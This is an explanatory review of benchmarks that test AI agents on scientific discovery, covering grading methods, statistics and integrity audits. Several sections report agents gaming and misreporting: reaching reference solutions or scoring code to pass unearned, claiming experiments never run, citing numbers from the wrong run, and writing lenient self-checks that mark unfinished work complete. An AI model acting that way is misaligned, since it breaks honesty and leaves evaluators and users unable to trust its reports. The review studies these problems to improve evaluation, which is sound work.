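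Evaluators could check whether an agent's explanation matches its function by running the function. If the explanation calls a force inverse-square, doubling the distance should cut the force to 25% of its original value. A function that divides by r^1.5 instead would give 35%. In a sample submission that Wiemann and colleagues print, a comment in the code describes the acceleration as independent of p₂. An evaluator could change only p₂ and see whether the particle moves differently. The SciLaws-Real judge already runs tests of this kind, but it compares the results with requirements from the scientific literature, not with the agent's explanation.

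A more demanding check would be to have a second model write a program from the agent's explanation alone, then compare its predictions with those of the agent's program. This would catch explanations that contradict the agent's program, as well as those too vague to predict anything. The second model would also make errors, so graders would need to check what caused a mismatch before deducting marks.

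### Passing without doing the task

An agent that can run code may find a way to pass without doing the work. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from benchmarks for programming and general computer tasks. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 runs that had received full marks on one of five such benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the agent got full marks without properly completing the intended task.

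Grader errors cause some unearned passes. In one run, the agent wrote all seven required tests but put them in the wrong file, and the grader still accepted them. Luo and colleagues count a pass as a violation only if the record shows that the agent knowingly bypassed the task or misrepresented its work, and that doing so affected its grade or was meant to.

Violation rates were highest on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Many of the violations involved reference solutions that the agents were not supposed to be able to access.

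| Model | Passed tasks in the comparison | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rise up to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fits the idea that more capable agents find more loopholes. The fall afterwards is harder to interpret because Luo and colleagues did not standardize what each model could access. The newest models may be less inclined to look for answers, or the answers may have been harder to reach.

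Another possible reason for the drop is that the audit covers only passes, so a task is no longer counted if a model stops taking a shortcut and then fails it. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed a violation on most of the tasks that only it passed. But on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's violation rate was still 67%, so this effect explains only about 7 points of the drop.

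Each rate is also a share of tasks, and a task counts if any of the model's passing attempts contained a violation. This makes the rates higher than the share of individual attempts would be. Rates on other benchmarks were much lower. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 13% and Claude Opus 5 had 4%.

How often an agent exploits the scoring can depend heavily on the benchmark's design. Luo and colleagues cite an audit of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR found that o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another. This may be because the agent could see the scoring code in the first benchmark. Luo and colleagues also cite a project that examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and found that an agent could exploit 16% of them using only the task description.

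These figures do not apply directly to hidden-law benchmarks. Many programming tasks come from real software and already have published solutions. The law of a generated world exists only in the evaluator's files, so an agent can look it up only if its tools can reach those files. In SciLaws-Real, an agent that found a published formula would only match the reference and score 0.5 for fit.

### How evaluators can close the gaps

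The most basic protection is to keep the agent away from the evaluator's files. In SciLaws-Bench, the agent's Python environment allows only a short list of mathematical and data-handling libraries and blocks access to files and the network. Unsatz is stricter. Its agents can't run their own code and have only three tools, which let them act on the world, reread earlier results and finish. This gives them fewer ways to reach the evaluator's files, but they also can't analyze their data as a working scientist would.

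DiscoverPhysics uses private worlds and Unsatz uses secret seeds so that an agent can't know the answers before it starts. Test scores also need to stay hidden during the session, because an agent that sees its score can keep adjusting its program until it passes. Unsatz lets agents submit as often as they like, but each reply reports only how well the program fits the agent's own data. The evaluator scores the last submission after the session ends.

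Reviewing the logs can reveal shortcuts that these measures missed. Luo and colleagues first use a program to scan each passing run for suspicious signs. A judge then classifies the run, a second judge tries to overturn the verdict, and another model settles any disagreement. The later steps changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

There is little evidence that this auditing works. Two of the researchers classified 39 runs and agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 of them (87%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25 because they put most runs in the same category. In all five disagreements, the same researcher was stricter. With violations as a separate category, they agreed on 31 runs, and the automated verdicts matched all 31, but those are the runs that people found easiest to agree on. An audit can therefore find clear violations, but its count of unearned passes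 depends on how strict the auditor is.

After finding a shortcut, evaluators have to check that they have closed it. The obvious test is to repeat the recorded actions and see whether they still work. On one task they no longer worked, but the environment still contained another copy of the protected material. When Luo and colleagues ran the task again, an agent found the copy in one of seven attempts. They removed it, and in the next set of attempts no agent reached the material and one passed honestly.

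Fresh attempts after a repair also show whether the task is still possible. On a task about reconstructing a description of a robot, three models had passed by finding an existing description. After the repair, each model tried three times and only one of the nine attempts passed, so the original scores had made the task look much easier than it was. The researchers tested repairs on only three tasks, so the results illustrate the method but don't show how reliable it is.

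Repeated runs address a different problem, which is that one good or bad session can misrepresent an agent. Ji and colleagues had four agents investigate the same worlds three times, with new measurement noise each time. GPT-6 Astra solved 11, 13 and 13 of 20 worlds, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 9, 8 and 12. The totals were fairly stable, but results on individual worlds varied more. When one of these two agents failed a world the first time, it solved that world in 30% of later attempts. When it succeeded the first time, it failed in 15% of later attempts.

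For a fixed number of sessions, testing an agent on new worlds usually gives a more precise estimate of its success rate than repeating worlds. Ji and colleagues calculated that the estimate from three sessions on each of 27 worlds would have 1.4 to 2.0 times the variance of the estimate from one session on each of 80 worlds. Repeats are more useful for checking a surprising result on a particular world or replacing a session that failed for technical reasons.

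In the second case, the evaluator has to choose which sessions to repeat without looking at the scores, because repeating only the failures could raise the total but not lower it. In the Unsatz experiment where agents received the correct program for a related world, the model provider cut off 9 of 72 sessions. Ji and colleagues repeated every session in the affected groups, including those that had gone well. The number of related worlds solved rose from 9 to 10 out of 36.

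Repeating the test can't expose a shortcut that works every time. An agent that finds a leaked answer in every session will look more reliable than one that works out the answer itself.

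## What can be checked when nobody knows the answer?

Suppose an agent studies how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before it gives the wrong answer, and reports a limit of 3%. If nobody has answered the question before, the evaluator has no hidden law or published result to compare with the 3%. The evaluator can still check whether the agent ran the experiments it describes, whether the 3% came from those experiments, and whether the agent ruled out other explanations. A paper that passes all of these checks could still give the wrong limit, but many papers fail at least one of them.

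### Conditions that a scientist sets in advance

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the noise question and 14 other open problems. They recruited ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories. The scientists proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what a successful follow-up would have to show. In some problems, the agent has to improve a method, for example by reconstructing a function from fewer measurements. About half are exploratory, so the agent must first decide which experiment would answer the question.

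The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed specification. It hands in a new paper with its own code and logs. It has internet access and no time limit, and the evaluators restart it up to five times so it can review and improve its work. The specification states everything the evaluators will check, under three conditions.

| Condition | What it covers | Example of a requirement |
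|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The paper describes the work truthfully | Every reported number traces to a log |
| Completeness | The agent hands in all the required material | A dated plan, written before the evaluation runs |
| Sufficiency | The result meets the scientist's standard | On at least four of five test functions, the new method needs at most half as many measurements as the old ones |

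A judge, GPT-6 Astra, grades each submission four times against a list of specific requirements. A requirement counts as met if the judge marks it as met at least three times, and a submission has to meet every requirement to satisfy a condition.

None of the 135 submissions from nine agents satisfied all three conditions: 114 failed on integrity, only one was complete, and none met the scientist's standard. The table shows five of the nine agents.

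| Agent | Papers that passed integrity, out of 15 | Integrity requirements met | Other requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

As with the LongChang reports, the all-or-nothing rule accounts for some of the failures, since a submission must meet every integrity requirement, and there are about 18 on average. If meeting 90% of them had been enough, Claude Opus 5.5 would have passed on nine papers instead of four. But the six agents that never passed would still have passed on none, because on average they failed at least a third of the requirements.

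The zero for sufficiency is harder to interpret because submissions failed for different reasons. Lee and colleagues found that 83 missed the scientific targets. The other 52 had problems such as missing records, departures from the required method or weak analysis, so some of them may contain useful results.

An agent may miss a target because the target is impossible to reach. In one task, the agent has to cut the number of random probes in a training method by a factor of five without losing accuracy. Nobody has done this, and the evaluators can't check beforehand that it is possible, as the designer of a simulated world could. The scientist allowed partial credit for smaller reductions, taking into account whether the paper establishes a limit on larger ones, but partial credit isn't enough to pass.

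The conditions are also only a minimum. To see what they leave out, Lee and colleagues gave the scientists anonymous papers by three of the agents and compared the scientists' criticisms with the judge's verdicts.

| What the scientists commented on | Criticisms | Covered by the requirements | Judge agreed, among those covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
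| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

In the last row, the requirements covered 55 of the 73 criticisms and the judge agreed with 35, so the grading captured just under half of the scientists' criticisms of quality. One scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without showing how that work motivated the new method. The judge had rated the same discussion substantive because the paper compared its method with several others.

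This comparison starts from faults that the scientists found, so it is a good test of whether the judge misses real faults but a poor test of whether the judge reports faults that a scientist would dismiss.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

The most common of these integrity failures were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work that the agent never did (68). Most of the failures were not fraud, and only two submissions presented hard-coded values as computed results.

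Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced individual numbers in the same papers. They labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The rest had no source in the files. The agent may have invented them, or it may have calculated them without saving the results.

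In one paper, the agent reported a result of 0.1000 for a model that processes raw sensor data. That value appears 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match is a configuration setting, not a result. A check that only searches for the number would accept the claim. On the labeled data, this kind of check accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the result files. It then repeats the comparison with up to ten nearby values, which for 0.4583 range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the number only if the labels match well enough and no nearby value matches as well.

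The program certified 85 of the labeled numbers, and human annotators could trace 78 of those to the right source. But they could also trace most of the numbers it did not certify. An evaluator can therefore use the program to confirm numbers, but a missing certification does not show that an agent misreported.

A number can trace perfectly to its source and still be wrong. In a study of colour perception, GLM-5.3 had to calculate the variance inflation factor, which measures how much the overlap between inputs increases the uncertainty of a fitted coefficient. The correct formula is

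1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of one input's variation that the other inputs explain. The agent's code calculated 1/R² instead. With R² = 0.9, the correct factor is 10 and the agent's is about 1.1, which would make a serious problem look negligible. The agent marked the calculation as passed.

Lee and colleagues found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 sessions they inspected. In another session, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments at two settings but scheduled some of them at only one. It then wrote a completion check that took its list of experiments from the schedule instead of the plan. The check showed 41 of 41 runs as finished, although four planned runs had never started.

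### Review by people who did the same study

An expert who reads a finished paper can object to anything in it, including flaws that a scientist setting conditions in advance might not have anticipated. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They then asked the papers' authors, who had already spent months on the same questions, to review what the agent produced. They call this a shadow evaluation.

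One question was about how a language model's personas are structured and how well researchers can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when new data differ from the data a tabular model is meant to handle. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in the open-source system OpenClaw, had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, a separate computing budget and full web access. It could not look up the authors' findings because they were not yet public.

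The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1. The reviewers thought the agent's early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, and found a few minor results interesting. The agent did the engineering without help, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments.

The agent's choice of experiments was much weaker. In the detector study, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after tests on data with artificial changes. It then argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about this negative result. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. In the personas study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

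The research agent could send drafts to a separate reviewing agent, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The research agent responded mainly by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, and both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex system. The new agent improved on the earlier one by finding a real dataset whose distribution had shifted, but its experiments were too small and it made no novel contribution. It used up its model budget in just over two days.

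An agent's failure is easier to interpret in a shadow evaluation than on a problem nobody has tried. A human team had already learned enough about each question to write a paper, so the questions were probably not hopeless. The comparison between agents and humans is still unequal, because the human teams had months and far more computing time.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. But the main objections don't seem to depend on such preferences, since AI reviewers without the original papers raised many of the same ones. Ordinary blind review would remove some of the bias but add a lot of noise. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

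The larger limitation is that the study covers only two questions. The reviews are good evidence that these papers were poor, and they explain why, but two questions are too few to reliably estimate how often AI research succeeds in general.

### Why did only one study find widespread integrity failures?

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, although seven of eleven collaborators had predicted before the experiment that the agent would cherry-pick its results or keep analyzing the data until something looked significant. The agent began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed the integrity condition on all 15 of its papers in Into the Unknown.

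| | Shadow evaluations | Into the Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with Claude Opus 4.8 | Two main runs | 15 |
| What counts as a failure | Hiding or misrepresenting work to support a more compelling conclusion | Missing any one of about 18 requirements |
| Who looks for it | Researchers reading logs and code | A judge model, four times per submission |
| Task | One broad question, with a free choice of method | A detailed specification with many required experiments |

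The definitions probably explain most of the difference. All 15 of Claude Opus 4.8's papers in Into the Unknown had some mismatch with their code, and 12 had numbers that contradicted the records, but none had hard-coded results. A number copied from the wrong run fails the integrity condition even if it makes the result look worse. Under the definition Kirgis and colleagues used, it would count as reward hacking only if it helped the paper's case. Confusingly, the integrity list is labeled a reward-hacking check in the working files for Into the Unknown.

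The definitions don't fully explain the difference in results, since nine of the 15 papers claimed work that the agent had not done, and some of those claims would probably count as misrepresentation under either definition. But two runs are too few to show that the problem was absent from the shadow evaluations. If 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's papers there contained such a claim, both runs would still be clean 16% of the time.

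The tasks may also have made a difference. An agent with a long list of required experiments has many chances to claim it finished one when it didn't. In the shadow evaluations, the agent could choose its own experiments and write up a negative result. The main agent also had instructions to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught five results that they had invented or misreported. Without those instructions, such results might have ended up in the final papers.

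The judge's strictness may explain part of the gap. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions from Into the Unknown with Claude Opus 5.5 in a different software setup, and twice as many passed the integrity check. The count of 114 failures therefore depends on the judge, but the ranking of the agents seems to depend on it less, since both judges put the groups of developers in the same order.

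An evaluator could compare the two studies directly without new agent runs, because Kirgis and colleagues have released agent files. The evaluator could check those files against a similar list of integrity requirements and run the number-tracing program on them. If the papers turned out to have many misattributed numbers, the two studies' findings about the agents would be consistent, and the main difference would be in their definitions of dishonesty.

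### Judging the evidence for any claim

Both of these methods need an expert for each new problem. *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026), from the group TruthInsight-AI, describes a way to grade discoveries without one. Its 40 tasks use data from published studies in ten fields, but the agent doesn't have to reach the original researchers' findings.

The agent gets a neutral research goal, the data, and a description of the variables and experimental conditions, but not the study's conclusions or methods. The benchmark's designers use the study only to check that the data contain something to discover. They run eight checks per task. They re-derive two of the study's main results from the data the agent will receive, then repeat each analysis three times, once with a different sample, once with a different method, and once with a different definition of what they are measuring.

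After the run, a judge applies the same 29 criteria to whatever claims the agent made. An unexpected finding or a null result can score as well as the published finding if the evidence is equally good. Four agent systems using the same language model scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. Their scores varied much more across the six types of criteria.

| What the judge looks for | Approximate share of points earned |
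|---|---|
| Evidence that others can inspect and verify | 78–80% |
| A claim that adds to earlier knowledge | 80–90% |
| A statement of what would overturn the claim | 20–40% |
| Controls that test other explanations | 13% |
| Results that survive changes to the data or analysis | 7–13% |
| Support from another dataset | Close to 0% |

Suppose an agent finds that warm samples of a material conduct better than cold ones, but one laboratory measured all the warm samples and another measured all the cold ones. If the agent keeps perfect records and reports the difference accurately, the judge can credit it for evidence that others can inspect, even though the difference may come from the laboratories' instruments. To support the claim about temperature, the agent would need a control, such as comparing warm and cold samples measured by the same laboratory. The scores suggest that agents rarely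 run such controls.

Some of the low scores may be due to the design of the tasks. Each task's data must include repeats, varied conditions, controls or alternative analyses, but need not include a second, independent dataset, so an agent may have had no practical way to earn the points in the last row.

The high score for new knowledge is also open to question, because a language model may have read the original study in training. The judge compares each claim with the literature from before that study, which appeared between 2018 and 2024, so a finding that the model recalls from the study and supports with the data will still count as new. The designers acknowledge that they can't rule out such exposure.

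This method suits open-ended work better than a score for matching a known conclusion, because no target paper limits what an agent can find. But the score measures only how well the agent has supported a claim, and a claim with good controls can still be false.

### Goals that a program can measure

Even when nobody knows the best possible answer, a program can sometimes measure whether a new answer is better than an old one. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), agents start with a working solution to an engineering problem and try to improve it within a time limit. A separate program scores the final version on development cases and on hidden ones. If a solution scores 90% on the development cases and 70% on the hidden ones, the 20-point gap suggests that part of the improvement does not carry over to new cases.

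The benchmark converts each measurement r into a score:

(r − b) / (c − b)

where b is the starting solution's result and c is the ceiling. The score can't go below 0 or above 1. Some ceilings are exact, such as solving every chess puzzle in a set. For other tasks nobody knows the best possible result, so the designers estimate it or add a small margin to the best known one.

In a task about the cost of concrete, for example, the ceiling is 0.37% below the cost of the best known design. Suppose the starting design costs 100 and the best known one costs 90, so the ceiling is about 89.67. If the program used cost directly as the measurement, an agent that matched the best known design would score 10/10.33, or about 97%. Costs of 89.67 and 80 would both score 100%. That score would show that the agent had beaten the best known design but not by how much, so a reader would also need the raw costs.

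Agents can do very well when the goal is this clear. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built solutions on all six AI engineering tasks. In *Into the Unknown*, only four of the same model's 15 papers met the integrity condition, and none met the scientists' standard. The two benchmarks differ in subject and grading strictness, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a measurable goal. Beating one human solution also doesn't show that the agent would beat the best solution people could build with more time.

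A measurable goal makes grading objective and easy to repeat, but someone has to choose the goal first. Kirgis and colleagues point out that much of research is deciding which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an approach. In an optimization task, the designer has already made many of those decisions.

Some questions also change when an evaluator turns them into a score. If an agent earned more points for reporting a higher noise limit, it could raise the limit by testing the quantum algorithm on an easier problem, but it would learn less about when the algorithm fails. The evaluator could prevent this by fixing the problem, the type of noise and the definition of failure, but choosing those well is much of the scientific work.

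### What a proof checker can settle

A proof checker can confirm a new mathematical result without an answer key, an expert's opinion or a comparison with earlier work. This program tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps, and it accepts the proof only if every step does, regardless of who or what wrote it. For example, one can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as 2a and 2b and showing that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b).

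The Kepler conjecture shows how much formal proof checking can add to expert review. It states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the usual way of stacking oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not verify all of it. Hales and a large team then wrote a formal version, which proof checkers confirmed in 2014.

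People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they mean. If someone mistakenly defined even numbers as multiples of four, the checker would accept a valid proof about multiples of four. The checker also can't measure a theorem's importance.

For the noise question, a proof could show that an algorithm tolerates 3% noise under a particular mathematical model of the hardware, but confirming that real hardware follows the model would take measurements on a device.

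## What do the scores say about agents' ability to do science?

The strongest agents of late 2026 solve roughly half of the hidden-law problems, but the figure depends heavily on the benchmark. The table lists leading results with their dates. One row comes from *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which presents EpiCompass, software that makes a language model keep a running record of its hypotheses and the evidence for and against each one.

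| Benchmark | Date | What counts as success | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench | October 2025 | A judge accepts the formula's form, ignoring constants | GPT-5 | 72.9% overall, 29.9% on the hardest tasks |
| NewtonBench | November 2026 | The same | Muse-Glimmer-30B with EpiCompass | 72.1% overall, 16.7% on the hardest tasks |
| DiscoverPhysics | May 2026 | Accurate predictions and an explanation score of at least 9 out of 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% in one attempt, 50.0% at least once in five |
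| SciLaws-Parallel | September 2026 | A judge finds the whole hidden structure in the formula | GPT-6 | 42% |
| Unsatz | November 2026 | Accurate predictions in every group of hidden tests | GPT-6 Astra | 48 of 80 worlds (60%) |
| Unsatz | November 2026 | The same | Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 of 80 worlds (47.5%) |

The 72.9% for GPT-5 comes from a preprint, but a summary of the later conference version by Zheng and colleagues gives 75.9%. Nobody appears to have published NewtonBench or DiscoverPhysics results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the rows for those benchmarks probably understate what the best current models can do.

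### Why the percentages are not comparable

GPT-5 scored 72.9% on NewtonBench and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26.4% on DiscoverPhysics, but the benchmarks grade answers too differently for these scores to show which model is better at science. A formula can pass NewtonBench with badly wrong constants, while a DiscoverPhysics submission needs both good predictions and a nearly complete explanation.

Overall scores also depend on the mix of easy and hard problems. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 92.4% of the easiest NewtonBench tasks, in which the agent sees the output of an easy law directly, but only 29.9% of the hardest, in which a hard law is one step in a complex system. GPT-5 would have scored 48.6% if the benchmark contained only its complex systems. Models with similar overall scores can also differ on the hardest tasks. With EpiCompass, Muse-Glimmer-30B comes within a point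 of GPT-5 overall but solves only about half as many of these tasks.

Even the ranking of the models can change from one benchmark to another. Yu and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks, using the same simple agent loop each time. The last column is for ActiveSciBench-Chem, a set of simulated enzyme reactions.

| Model | NewtonBench | DiscoverPhysics, one attempt | ActiveSciBench-Chem |
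|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 0% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 0% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 6.1% | 87.7% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash came last on NewtonBench and first on the other two benchmarks. Its 6.1% pass rate on DiscoverPhysics probably reflects only two passes in 33 sessions, but its average prediction error there was also about 200 times smaller than Flash-Lite's. Someone using NewtonBench scores to choose a model for enzyme research would have passed over Gemini 3.7 Flash, even though it scored highest on the enzyme benchmark.

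A score also depends on the whole setup, not just the model. EpiCompass raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's NewtonBench score from 37.7% to 53.0% with the same limit on experiments. GPT-4.1 with a code interpreter scored 18.1% on medium-difficulty laws it could observe directly in the original study, and 37.5% when Mandve and Fernando tested it with a different agent loop, a different judge and only one version of each law. Their figure comes from 24 runs, so chance may account for part of the gap.

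They also found that NewtonBench's error measure skips inputs for which a submission returns no valid number. One formula for the refraction of light gave predictions at only 770 of the 4,259 test points where the true law has a value. The formula still received an ordinary-looking error of 0.957, which counted toward the average as usual.

### Which rankings hold up

Unsatz has the clearest statistics. GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the worlds (95% confidence interval 49–70%), and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 47.5% (37–58%). The overlapping intervals leave open whether the order is luck, but both agents investigated the same 80 worlds, so one can compare them world by world.

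They had the same result on 66 worlds, solving 36 and failing 30. GPT-6 Astra solved 12 of the remaining 14 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 2. If the agents were equally good, each of these 14 worlds would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 0.013

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways one agent could win none, one or two of the 14. Ji and colleagues used this calculation, the exact McNemar test, to compare pairs of agents. Claude Fable 5.1 is also clearly ahead of Muse Spark 1.3, which came third with 24 worlds (16 to 2, p = 0.001). The other agents solved between 17 and 23 worlds. No two agents from third place down differ significantly, so the data support a first place, a second place and a group of seven below them.

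Ji and colleagues estimate a standard error of 4.6 percentage points for the difference between two agents. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 12.5 points, or 2.7 standard errors. The standard error applies to new worlds from the same 20 domains, and the lead could be smaller with other domains. GPT-6 Astra solved 8 of the 12 network worlds, while the other eight agents together succeeded in 4 of 96 attempts. Without the three network domains, its lead over Claude Fable 5.1 would shrink from ten worlds to between two and six.

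The scores are also uncertain because an agent can get a different verdict when it investigates the same world again. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra got the same verdict as the first time in 78% of repeat sessions. In the three rounds on the same 20 worlds, Claude Fable 5.1's best total was 12 and GPT-6 Astra's worst was 11, so a study with only 20 worlds and one session on each could have ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first.

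Claude Opus 4.7 passed three more of DiscoverPhysics's 22 worlds in five attempts than GPT-5.5 did. That difference is far too small to establish which model is better on this measure. Even if Claude Opus 4.7 had passed every world that GPT-5.5 did, plus three more, the same paired test would give p = 0.25.

NewtonBench has 324 tasks, but they all come from 12 textbook laws, and each altered law appears in three settings. GPT-5's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across four runs, so it is repeatable on these laws but might not be similar on others. The models' average accuracy ranged from 18% on one law to 54% on another. In Mandve and Fernando's study, a procedure for planning experiments raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on average, but accuracy rose on only two laws and did not change on the other ten.

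SciLaws-Bench has more varied problems, 118 in all. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-6 with GPT-5.5 problem by problem and found good evidence that GPT-6 is better at recovering hidden structure, where it scored 14.2 points higher on average. They could not establish that it is better at fitting real data or at producing scientifically valid formulas.

### One attempt or several

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of its attempts at DiscoverPhysics worlds, and it passed 50% of the worlds at least once in five attempts. It passed eleven worlds slightly more than half the time and never passed the other eleven. If every world had been equally hard for it, five attempts would have raised its score to about 78% (1 − 0.736⁵). The five-attempt score is therefore a good guide to which worlds are within the model's reach, but it poorly predicts what a user would get from a single session.

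ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, reports each model's best result from several attempts. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe Albert, an agent that has up to 24 hours to find about five hidden rules in each of five virtual worlds. They run each model three times per world, so a model that found one, two and four rules would score four, although its average is 2.3. Wrong rules don't reduce the score, so, as they point out, a model that finds three rules and invents two others may score the same as one that finds three and stops.

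### Choosing among candidate laws

Outside a benchmark, several attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one is right. Huang and colleagues tested whether a model can do this itself. GPT-5.4-mini worked on each SciLaws-Real problem many times, then chose one of its final formulas without seeing any scores. For comparison, the researchers picked the formula that scored best on each measure.

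When the model produced 20 formulas instead of 5, the best scores in the pool rose by 4.5 percentage points for fit and 5.3 points for scientific validity. The scores of the formulas it chose rose by less than 2 points on either measure, so it mostly failed to pick the better ones.

Within single sessions, too, several weaker models tried formulas that fitted the hidden data about as well as the leading models' best ones, but then submitted worse ones. Part of the difference between strong and weak models may therefore be how well they judge formulas rather than how well they think of them.

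Some of these missed gains are due to luck, and a model can't be expected to recognize a formula that fits the hidden data only by chance.

Poor selection also seems to matter less in Unsatz, where agents seldom replaced a submission that solved the world with one that didn't. But the count of these cases covers only submitted programs, so it may miss good ones that agents fitted but never submitted.

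### Should the reasoning count when the answer is right?

An agent can reach a correct law through poor reasoning. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than 25,000 runs by three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. The tasks covered eight areas. Some, such as running a molecular simulation, have a well-defined procedure, while others, such as identifying the ions in a solution, require the agent to form and test hypotheses.

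Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the session records. It labeled each step, for example as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief, and marked which steps depended on which. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for good and bad patterns of reasoning.

| What happened in the session | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| The agent never changed a belief | 71% |
| The agent obtained a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
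| The agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agents carry out scientific procedures without reasoning scientifically, and that the way they work cannot justify the knowledge they produce.

The figures are worrying but easy to misread. The 68% is the share of sessions in which the agent left at least one result unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Long sessions are therefore more likely to count, even if the agent rarely overlooks a result. The 26% is also hard to judge on its own, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise, and a task with a fixed procedure may involve no hypothesis at all.

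The agents ignored evidence most often in the procedural tasks (82%) and least often in those that depend on hypotheses (60%), although they did better on the procedural ones. A record contains only what the agent wrote down, so a result it considered but didn't mention looks the same as one it ignored. All three models date from 2024 or 2025.

Ríos-García and colleagues also link poor reasoning to unreliability. In two of the hardest areas, an agent had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of four to six attempts. But an agent that succeeds half the time has only a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row, however well it reasons, so this result adds little to the observation that the agents often failed.

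Yu and colleagues provide newer and more direct evidence that the process affects the result. They examined 243 NewtonBench sessions by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Of these, 25.1% contained claims that the model's own data didn't support, and in 15.7% the model kept a hypothesis after identifying evidence that contradicted it. With EpiCompass, these rates fell to 19.8% and 9.5%, and the share of correct formulas rose from 46.6% to 60.9%.

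EpiCompass does several things, including generating four candidate hypotheses at a time and checking the final answer against all the evidence. When Yu and colleagues removed only the step in which the model updates its beliefs, accuracy fell to 57.7% on NewtonBench, and from 79.0% to 67.9% on the enzyme reactions. Updating beliefs seems to help, though it accounts for only a small part of the gain on NewtonBench.

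These results also cast doubt on another of Ríos-García and colleagues' conclusions, that better software around the model can't fix the problem. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the surrounding software for 1.5%. However, they compared only two kinds of software, both simple loops in which the model calls a tool and reads the result, so it is not surprising that the choice between them made little difference.

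When a benchmark has a known law and demanding tests, it is probably best to give a correct answer full credit and report the quality of the reasoning separately. The evaluator already knows that the answer is right, and deducting marks for the reasoning could penalize an agent that guessed well early or did much of its reasoning without writing it down.

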